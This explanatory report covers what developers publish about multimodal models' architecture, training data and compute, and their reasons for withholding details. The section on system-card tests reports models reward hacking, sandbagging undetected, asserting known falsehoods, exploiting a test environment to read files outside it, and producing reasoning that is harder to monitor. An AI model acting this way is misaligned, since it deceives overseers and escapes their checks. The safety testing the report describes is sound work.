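# What AI developers publish about their multimodal models, and what they withhold

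## Multimodal models and what a report on one contains

A multimodal foundation model is a large general-purpose model trained on text together with images, audio or video. Examples include Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and the Qwen3-VL models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A user can give them a photograph or a scanned invoice along with a question and receive an answer in text. Some of the companies and institutes that build such models publish test scores and little about their methods. Others let anyone download the trained model and outline how they made it, and a few also release the training data and code. Readers need to understand how the models work to know what a developer could have disclosed and spot what it left out.

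### How a picture reaches the language model

Most image-and-text models have three parts. The vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), each describing one patch of the image. The connector, which some developers call a merger or projector, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the user's text together and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarizes Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, as placing the converted patch vectors beside the word vectors in the language model's input.

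*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 converts an image into tokens. The encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens per image, each standing for sixteen patches. Keeping more tokens preserves more detail, which matters for small print, but requires more computation for every image.

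Some recent models do without the encoder. Apertus 1.5, built by a group of Swiss public institutions, turns pictures into something closer to text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that a separate program replaces each block of 16 × 16 pixels with one code from a fixed list of 131,072, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. Each second of sound becomes 40 codes. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google replaced the vision encoder in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which had 550 million parameters, with a single projection of 35 million. The projection feeds raw patches of pixels almost directly into the language model, and the model handles raw audio in a similar way. Users can't easily tell from an answer about a picture which of these designs produced it.

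### Training in stages

The encoder usually comes first. It is commonly trained by contrastive learning, in which it learns to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Many developers instead start from an encoder that someone else has published. Alibaba's Qwen team trained an encoder from scratch for Qwen2.5-VL, using a public collection called DataComp and some in-house data, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). For Qwen3-VL, the team took SigLIP-2, an encoder with public weights, and trained it further.

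Joint pre-training follows. The developer attaches the encoder to a language model that has already learned from text, and trains the combination on a very large body of mixed material. The team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) divides this into four steps:

| Step | Parts that change | Training tokens | Sequence length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Connector only | 67 billion | 8,192 |
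| Multimodal pre-training | All | about 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Long-context pre-training | All | about 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Ultra-long-context adaptation | All | 100 billion | 262,144 |

Pre-training yields a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, addresses this by training the model on examples of requests and good answers. The Qwen team used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text-only. It then applied distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, in this case a stronger "teacher" model. This step used only text, although the resulting model also handles images. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

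### What the models learn from

Pre-training material commonly takes three forms. Captioned images pair a picture with a short description that matches it closely. Interleaved documents are web pages or books with the pictures left in place, so the text is longer and less closely related to any one picture. Developers include text-only material to preserve the language ability the model had before image training.

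In *MM1*, McKinzie, Gan and colleagues at Apple (2024) used 2 billion captioned images, another 300 million with machine-written captions, 600 million interleaved documents and 2 trillion tokens of text. After testing other proportions, they settled on a mixture of 45 per cent captioned images, 45 per cent interleaved documents and 10 per cent text. Xu and colleagues used a much larger share of text, about 60 per cent of pre-training for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model and 55 per cent for the larger. Competent teams evidently disagree on the balance, which is a reason to want reports to include the figures.

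The developer of a multimodal model therefore has more to disclose than the developer of a text model. The encoder has its own training history, sometimes at another company. Captions often come from other models. The Qwen team used a version of Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite captions the team had found on the web. Xu and colleagues generated new captions where the originals were missing or uninformative, and warned that synthetic captions can still contain factual errors. To trace such an error, a reader needs to know which model wrote the caption.

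Even the number of tokens in a dataset depends on the model's design. Apertus 1.5 uses image codes from a model called Emu3.5, which take up a quarter as many tokens as those of its predecessor, Emu3, for the same picture. The same photo collection would therefore count for four times as many tokens under the older scheme. Totals that combine different kinds of data are even harder to interpret. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video. Readers cannot tell from that total alone whether audio made up a third of the training data or a thousandth.

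### The documents that developers issue

Developers spread this information over several types of document, and the type goes a long way towards deciding what a reader will find.

A research paper is meant to establish a result that other researchers can use, and it normally goes through peer review. Even then, sharing materials is voluntary. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist that includes a question about open access to data and code. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reprints this checklist. Authors may answer "no", and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution.

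A technical report looks much like a research paper, but it is the developer's own account of a model, usually published at release and without peer review. The Qwen3-VL report covers the usual topics, with chapters on architecture, pre-training, data, post-training and test results. The developer decides how much detail to include in each chapter.

The model card is shorter and has a different purpose. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed records of one or two pages in nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. They were responding to faults found only after companies had deployed models, such as vision systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women. Above all, they wanted test results broken down by groups of people. They put less emphasis on training detail, accepting in their template that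 training data "may not be possible to provide", and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques. A card can therefore meet the original standard and leave most of the training undescribed.

Current cards are longer, but the added material is mostly on other subjects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has eight pages covering architecture type, data, hardware, distribution, benchmark results, intended use and safety. It lists categories of data, such as web documents, images and licensed material, but gives no amounts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card for known limitations and safety policies. The company's index page, *Model cards*, defines a model card as a simple overview of how a model was "designed and evaluated", and by November 2026 it listed dozens of them. Some templates make omissions easy to see. NVIDIA's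 *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, a card for one of Google's open models, has separate fields for the size of the text data and of the image data, and both are marked "Undisclosed". Datasets have a companion form, the data card. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for classifying releases, recommends that data cards cover the whole process of collecting and preparing the data.

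A system card is longer and deals mostly with safety tests and the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses hacking ability, resistance to misuse and the monitoring of the model's behaviour at length. It has a single sentence on training data, which mentions diverse datasets and filtering to reduce personal information. Its section on vision covers one group of tests, which use forbidden requests that combine text and images.

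Safety reports are narrower still. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers only severe risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines a threshold of dangerous capability and gives evidence, some from outside testers, that the model stays below it. Google DeepMind publishes the full results in these reports and a summary in its model cards. The newest type of report is the public training-data summary required by the European Union's AI Act, such as OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

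OpenAI has shifted from papers towards system cards. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) found substantial research-style papers for GPT-3 and GPT-4, then a mixture of system cards, model pages and release notes that do not match one another. Their review covers both text-only and multimodal models, so the shift is not specific to models that process images.

### A checklist of ten items

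Because these documents differ so much, comparing developers fairly requires checking everything each has published about a model against the same fixed list of items.

1. Parameter count. A reader can work out what hardware will run the model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for example, takes up 24 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision and under 8 in compressed form.
2. How images, audio and video enter the model. A reader can estimate what each picture costs to process and where fine detail may get lost.
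3. Amount of data per modality. A reader can judge whether a weakness, say in speech, may come from scarce training material.
4. Named data sources. A reader can obtain the same material, or search it for copyrighted works, personal information and test questions.
5. Data mixture, meaning the share that each source has. A reader can copy the balance, or try a different one and compare.
6. Training stages and settings. A reader can repeat the steps in order, with the same parts held fixed and the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).
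7. Training compute, the amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations. A reader can estimate the cost, and see whether a higher score came from a better method or from more computation.
8. Ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one part of a model or its training and measure the effect. A reader can find out which design choices mattered.
9. Evaluation setup and train–test overlap. A reader who has the prompts and scoring rules can repeat a test, and one who knows how much test material also appeared in the training data can tell how far memory may have inflated the score.
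10. Release of weights, code and data. A reader can run, inspect and alter the model without relying on the developer's description.

Some gaps do less harm than others, because a reader can fill them by calculation. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per parameter per token, two for running the model forward and four for correcting it:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the 2.1 trillion tokens of Qwen3-VL's three full-model steps would have needed roughly 2.5 × 10²² operations, not counting the earlier training of its encoder and language model. No similar formula gives the data mixture.

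The tenth item also determines what a model is usually called. The developer of a closed model, such as Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra, lets people use it through a service but does not release its weights, the trained parameters. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Qwen3-VL or Gemma 4, whether or not the developer also releases the data and code. A fully open model comes with weights, training data and training code, so that others can try to rebuild it. Xu and colleagues use a stricter definition for Apertus 1.5, adding recipes and "values", by which they mean a published charter for how the model should behave.

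These names don't indicate whether a developer has explained its choices. McKinzie and colleagues complained in 2024 that most work on multimodal models, both open and closed, revealed almost nothing about how the developers had arrived at their designs. The checklist therefore lists ablations separately.

### What "reproducible" can mean

People use the word for three different achievements, and they call for different disclosures.

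The most modest check is to rerun a test on the released model and see whether the published score holds. This requires access to the model and the evaluation setup, but no knowledge of how the model was trained. Downloadable weights make the check straightforward and also allow new tests. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports experiments on a Qwen3-VL and a Gemma 4 model that the researchers downloaded from a public site and ran, unmodified, on their university's computers. Testers can use a closed model only through a service, and the model behind it can change. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI cautions that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

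Retraining a model from released materials is far more demanding, because it requires the data, the code and the settings, including details that look trivial. Xu and colleagues considered running their image-coding program in a less precise number format, but rejected the idea after finding that 7 per cent of the codes would change. Someone repeating their work without knowing the number format could get noticeably different training data from the same pictures.

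If a developer describes an experiment exactly enough to repeat, other researchers can check the finding on their own models without the original weights or data. For instance, earlier work had reported that the design of the connector matters, but McKinzie and colleagues found little effect when they compared designs in their own models.

### Rebuilding a small model

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives the design that a university group would need to rebuild the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The model combines a language model from the Qwen3 family, the 300-million-parameter version of SigLIP-2 as the encoder, and a two-layer connector that merges each 2 × 2 square of patch vectors into one token. Additional connectors carry information from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The group would also need starting weights, which it could download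 for both the encoder and the language model.

In the alignment step, which is next, the group must train the connector on 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. The group has to stop here because data is the first thing it lacks. The Qwen team describes how it gathered and filtered its data, but much of that data is in-house, including 30 million samples for text recognition alone.

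The group could substitute public datasets, but it would then be building a similar model rather than the same one. The Qwen team says it raised the share of text-only data for the long-context step, but doesn't give the new share. Its table of training settings has no column for learning rate or batch size. The smaller models also learned from a stronger teacher model, and the group would need that model's outputs.

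If the group had chosen Apple's MM1 instead, it would have had the data mixture, the batch size and even a formula for the learning rate. But it would have had to stop one step sooner, because McKinzie and colleagues started from in-house language and image models. Two of their web collections were also internal.

Apertus 1.5 is the model the group could keep trying to reproduce, because Xu and colleagues list the version and licence of every dataset they used and release the preparation code, the training code and intermediate versions of the model. The obstacles are practical. The smallest model has 8 billion parameters, some of the web addresses in the image collections no longer work, and one raw collection fills about 700 terabytes.

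## What closed developers publish and what they leave out

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report of about a hundred pages. In one sentence near the start, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving out the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. GPT-4 was OpenAI's first flagship model to read images as well as text, but the report does not describe how images are fed into the model.

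### The change in 2023

OpenAI had been far more open three years earlier. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3, which handled only text, gave the parameter count (175 billion), the number of training tokens (300 billion) and the share of each source. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60 per cent of the mixture and Wikipedia 3 per cent. Anyone could put the first two numbers into the rule of thumb for training compute:

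$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

The paper's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The GPT-4 report gives neither of the numbers needed to repeat the calculation.

Afridi and colleagues date the first loss of detail a little earlier, to GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no main paper for that model and spread its documentation across alignment studies, product announcements and web pages. The full-length technical report published in 2023 was new in that it stated what it left out.

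Some of what remained was real science. OpenAI's researchers had trained a series of much smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before training finished. But the graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell from it how much GPT-4 used.

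The report also covers train–test overlap fairly well. The researchers picked three random 50-character strings from each exam question and searched the training data for them. They found parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, in the training data and left BIG-bench out of their results. They also ran the exams with and without image input. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 with images and 157 without. The report does not explain how the model's vision works.

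### Google's reports and cards

Google's first Gemini report, from December 2023, gives more detail on method. It describes the models as Transformer decoders, the standard design for language models, which use a memory-saving form of attention and accept about 32,000 tokens of input. The models receive video as a sequence of frames and audio as features from Google's existing speech model, and they can produce images as well as read them. The report gives parameter counts of 1.8 and 3.25 billion for the two smallest versions, which Google built for phones, but none for the two large ones.

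Google named the two generations of its own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), that it used for training, and disclosed that training the largest model spanned several data centres. It did not say how many chips it used or for how long. The data section lists web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. Google's researchers chose the mixture by running ablations on smaller models and changed it during training. The report gives neither the results of these ablations, which another team would want to see, nor the proportions they led to.

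The 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 is more specific about the hardware. Google trained the models on several groups of 8,960 chips each, again in more than one data centre. The report also discloses that the architecture is a sparse mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. It still describes the training data as a list of categories, now with a cutoff date of January 2025.

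The 2.5 report does include one detail that is useful to readers who work with video. Google trained the models to work with 66 tokens per frame as well as the earlier 258. Sampled at one frame per second, an hour of video at 258 tokens per frame takes 3,600 × 258, or about 929,000 tokens, which nearly fills an input limit of one million. At 66 tokens per frame, three hours take about 713,000 tokens and leave space for the sound. A developer can evidently explain at least part of the checklist's second item without giving away the recipe.

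Model cards contain much less than these reports. Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish one detailed technical report for each model family, and to use model cards for essentials such as known limitations and safety performance. A few months later, its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) described technical reports as similar to academic papers, covering capabilities, limitations and benchmark results. That description doesn't mention training methods, although the 2.5 report has a fair amount about them.

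Cards for derived models can disclose even less. Google DeepMind (2026) based Gemini Robotics-ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model takes in text, images, video and audio and helps robots reason about their surroundings. Its card lists the training data as the Gemini 3.5 datasets plus "additional datasets representing various embodied reasoning tasks". It refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the architecture, the data and how the data was processed.

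### Three cards against the checklist

The table below compares three cards with the ten-item checklist. For items about how a developer built its model, "not found" means the item is missing from the card's account of data and training. It does not mean the company has said it would not disclose the item.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) |
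|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parameter count | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 2. How images, audio and video enter | Not found | "Native" support for several modalities; no mechanism | Not found |
| 3. Data per modality | Not found in the card; broad size bands in the EU summary | Not found | Not found |
| 4. Named data sources | None in the card; Common Crawl in the EU summary | Categories only | The company's own crawler; otherwise categories |
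| 5. Data mixture | Not found | Not found | Called "proprietary" |
| 6. Stages and settings | Reinforcement learning; no settings | Kinds of pre-training and post-training data; no settings | Pre-training, then post-training; no settings |
| 7. Training compute | Not found | Type of chip; no amount | Not found |
| 8. Ablations | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 9. Evaluation setup and overlap | Safety tests in outline; some attacks kept out of training | Benchmark scores | Version of the model behind each test; a blocklist for one exam |
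| 10. Weights, code and data | Not released | Not released | Not released |

The companies have mostly stopped saying what they leave out. In 2023 OpenAI listed what it was withholding. In the training section of the GPT-6 Astra card, it gives a sentence about data and a paragraph about reasoning, without mentioning what it omits. Anthropic comes closest to openly refusing when it uses the word "proprietary". A reader who doesn't already know what a training description could contain may not notice that anything is missing.

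OpenAI's description of its data has also become less specific. Its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed three kinds of source for GPT-5.2: public internet material, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Nine months later, the equivalent sentence for GPT-6 Astra referred only to "diverse datasets", with the details in the separate EU summary.

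Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describe the training data in almost the same words. Both list a mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic does not say in that passage which models generated the synthetic data or how much of the training data it makes up. The Fable 5.1 card also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and looser safeguards.

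The latest releases seem to continue the pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) again has a section called "Model Data and Training", followed by long sections on dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), who covers each major release, reviews Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and titles the part on training "The Usual Model Training Summary".

All three companies say more about what they kept out of the training data than about what they put in. Google DeepMind mentions removing duplicates, respecting websites' instructions to crawlers, and filtering out pornographic, violent and illegal material. OpenAI's one sentence on data is partly about filtering. About a third of the sentences in Anthropic's passage on training describe its web crawler, which avoids pages behind passwords and lets website owners identify it. These details matter to website owners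 and people worried about privacy, but are little use for working out why a model misreads handwriting.

### Why one hardware figure is not enough

Developers sometimes release a fact about training at a launch event or in a press briefing and leave it out of the card's training section. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, at a site in Texas. This sounds like most of what a reader would need to estimate training compute, but the estimate requires three other quantities:

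$$C \approx n \times p \times u \times t$$

The launch figure gives a sense of the scale of the training run but not the total number of operations, which depends on the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the fraction of that speed achieved, and the length of the run. If each of 100,000 chips completed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a thirty-day run would come to about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and a ninety-day run to three times as many. The company might also have used the full set of chips for only part of the run.

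Training compute can't be estimated from parameter and token counts either. OpenAI's European summary lists the text data as more than 10 trillion tokens, with no upper limit, and OpenAI has not published a parameter count.

### Training facts in the safety chapters

Readers looking for training information in a system card may find more of it outside the section with "training" in its title, because developers disclose more when they need it to explain a safety result.

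The GPT-6 Astra card describes several of OpenAI's training methods in enough detail for another company to copy the ideas, but not how OpenAI carried them out. OpenAI trained the model against attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to make models ignore their instructions. It built new rules for users under 18 into post-training. It credits improvements in the model's behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

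Anthropic goes further in describing how its model behaved during training. Its card for Fable 5.1 has a chapter on alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends, and pages 97 to 103 of that chapter review training. The review covers signs that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Anthropic devotes only one page to what the training consisted of.

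### What fills the rest of the pages

Most of each card is about tests, and many of the results are unfavourable to the company. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent models, more often following instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be small. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that under adversarial testing the model could deliberately underperform without being detected.

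Developers also explain their test designs in some detail. To measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals), OpenAI gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withholds unsafe help every time. This standard is strict, since a model that resisted 99 per cent of independent attempts would resist all of a hundred attempts only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For another set of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, so that the score would reflect more than familiarity with attacks used in training.

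OpenAI also corrects test results after publication. It revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026. One change fixed health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, and another clarified which alignment tests its researchers had built after training. None of the logged changes concerns the section on data and training.

Outside testers have a visible but limited role. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how far Anthropic's model could automate AI research, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. Another partner found Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of the evaluations in its card itself. OpenAI includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Google's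 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing in its chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Comparing scores across cards is risky, even when the tests have similar names, because companies test different versions of their systems. OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful requests on the model alone, without the filters that protect the public service. Anthropic tests either Fable or Mythos, depending on whether it wants to measure the public product or the underlying ability, and notes which one it used. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports tests of abuse, worrying tendencies and dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses). xAI ran these tests on a version from shortly before release, while its public service adds input filters and a fixed safety prompt.

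### How much of it concerns images, audio and video

Very little of this testing is specific to images, audio or video. The multimodal section of the Fable 5.1 card runs from page 184 to page 190. The section on model welfare, which considers whether the model might have interests of its own, is almost four times as long. The multimodal section covers four capability tests: Chartography, BenchCAD, OSWorld 2.0 and GDP.pdf. OSWorld has the model operate a computer, so it measures planning and persistence as well as visual understanding. A few tests elsewhere in the card also involve images, including a multimodal version of a well-known coding benchmark.

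The vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card is no more than a page long. It reuses a set of safety tests that OpenAI introduced with an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI found that Astra generally did better on them than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a decline on hateful content that was not statistically significant. Because the tests cover only safety, a hospital that wants to know how often the model misreads scanned prescriptions would need a different test.

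No heading in the first ninety pages of the Gemini 4 Argon safety report mentions images, audio or video. This is partly because Google lists separate model cards for its audio models, its image and video generators, and its robotics models. Evidence on speech, for example, may well be in another card.

A modality can attract more attention when it is new. GPT-4o, released in 2024, could hold spoken conversations with almost no delay. Afridi and colleagues note that its system card raised concerns about voice cloning, identifying people by their voices, and copyrighted material, and described a single model trained on text, vision and audio. Image input is now an old feature, and vision gets a page. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the areas of improvement, beside coding and reasoning.

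### Page counts

System cards have become very long, but length is not a reliable measure of openness. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed readers to a passage in the "319 page system card" for Fable 5 in which Anthropic disclosed that it had made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example at designing the systems that train them. Users could hardly have discovered this themselves, so the disclosure was useful to them in a way that a parameter count would not have been.

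Yet the 319 pages contain less about the training itself than some much shorter documents. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods among the details that remained undisclosed at release. The eight-page Gemini 3 Pro card at least gives the type of architecture and chip.

The newer documents also give much less space to training than to safety topics, as their contents pages show. The Fable 5.1 card has more than two hundred pages. Its account of training data and process fits on page 11, while its alignment chapter takes up 49 pages. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI starts the section on data and training on page 6 and the next section on page 7, then spends about fifty pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report covers model training between pages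 8 and 9 and spends about fifteen pages on harmful manipulation.

New abilities require new tests, which make these documents longer. For example, a model that can hack needs a chapter on hacking. The training section has no similar reason to grow, and a company can reuse its old paragraph with the new model's name.

### Image and video generators

Unlike a system card, OpenAI's 2024 report on Sora, a video generator, explains how video enters the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had not done this for images. The system compresses a video, then cuts it into small blocks, each covering part of the picture for a short time. These blocks serve the same purpose as tokens in a language model. Sora learns to predict clean blocks from noisy ones. OpenAI also trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the training videos, because fuller descriptions made the results follow users' requests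 more closely.

The report covers the second item of the checklist reasonably well and has almost nothing on the rest. It shows sample videos at a base level of training compute, at four times that level and at thirty-two times, and the improvement is obvious. As with GPT-4, OpenAI gives the ratios but not the amounts. It says near the beginning, "Model and implementation details are not included in this report."

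## Reasons for withholding training details, and the objections

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety, in half a sentence, as reasons for leaving out how the company built the model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety in two interviews published the day after the release. "It is simply a competitive environment", he told Kahn (2023) in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says…*. He said safety would become a reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. Developers also have motives they discuss less readily, including the risk of lawsuits.

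### Competition

In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever defended withholding details by telling Vincent that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI's staff a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. "Training data is technology", he said, and OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. This is a fair description of a data mixture, because a rival who had Google's final proportions for Gemini could skip the experiments that led to them.

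Critics replied that OpenAI had benefited from a more open field and was now making its own work harder to replicate. Its founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. Sutskever said of that promise, "We were wrong." William Falcon, who created the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, accepted that a company had every right to keep its methods secret but thought OpenAI was setting a bad precedent.

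If secrecy protects a lead, the lead should show up in a comparison with developers who publish more. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Four other open-weight flagships, from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to Amazon Ergo in December 2026, were 71 to 175 days behind at release.

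Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on those with public test data and eight to ten months on those with private test data. These all measure general capability, and none of the headline figures covers images, audio or video separately.

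Someone who dislikes secrecy can conclude that it buys very little. A defender can answer that three months is a long time in a market where Anthropic released new versions of its main model in June, September and November, and that without secrecy the gap might have closed altogether. The figures can't decide between them, because a lead can have several causes. A simplified formula makes the difficulty clear:

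$$E = C \times e$$

A model's effective compute is its training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) multiplied by how much each operation achieves, which depends on methods and data. Suppose a closed model has four times the effective compute of an open-weight rival. Its developer may have used four times as much training compute with equally efficient methods, the same amount with methods four times as efficient, or twice as much with methods twice as efficient. A reader would need the training compute of both models to find out which, and closed developers withhold theirs.

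In Raschka's figures, Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on the day that Moonshot's Kimi was 93 days behind. Closed developers' secrecy affects Amazon and Moonshot alike, so the 84-day difference suggests that differences in money, data or in-house skill can open a gap nearly as large as the one between Kimi and the frontier.

Closed developers also have an advantage in their users' feedback, which rivals would still lack even if they could read a full description of the method. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users had helped refine GPT-4. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed labs will dominate one technical area by applying reinforcement learning directly to such feedback.

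Open releases also withhold training details, so comparing them with closed models does not compare full disclosure with secrecy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, asks for in its definition of open source AI. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private, which would make their lead longer than it looks.

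OpenAI has recently treated competition as a reason for withholding information that can be outweighed. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of how well its base models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He granted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Outside researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the models' prediction error on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Rivals can tell from this that OpenAI's training has improved sharply, but not how, and the record doesn't cover images or sound.

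### Safety

Sutskever told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change once it became easy to do a great deal of harm with a model. The strength of the safety argument depends on which detail is withheld. A disclosure makes a dangerous model easier to build if it reduces the money or skill required. The formula above shows which disclosures do so. A technique that doubles e halves the compute needed for the same result, so more groups can afford to try. Disclosing training methods that make a model better at hacking would also make a dangerous model easier to build. OpenAI (2025) says its security measures protect "high value algorithmic secrets", among other things.

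Parameter counts and training compute are less sensitive, because a would-be builder can learn from them how large the undertaking is but not how to carry it out. Most data sources are less sensitive still, since nobody gets much closer to a dangerous model by learning that a developer used Common Crawl. But a list of specialist virology collections might direct a reader to harmful material, and exact web addresses would help someone plant misleading pages before the next crawl. A developer could leave such entries out and name the rest. No one has explained how knowing the amount of test material in the training data would help an attacker.

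Withholding details can also make a model less safe to use. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need some idea of a model's training data to judge where it will fail, and that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow. Falcon asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes for a model they knew so little about. Afridi and colleagues observe that OpenAI has shared less detail for research as its models have spread into more real-world uses, so the objection is stronger now than it was in 2023.

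Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that wider study of models helps people develop safeguards. But his main argument was against open-sourcing AI, and a company can describe a model's training data, as Schmidt wanted, without releasing the model's weights. Much of the dispute comes from treating these two kinds of release as the same.

The strongest evidence for delay concerns hacking, and it compares models by whether their weights are public. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. That gives software makers half a year to fix flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. As with capability in general, it is unclear how much of the delay comes from secrecy about methods.

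### What came of the plan to consult third parties

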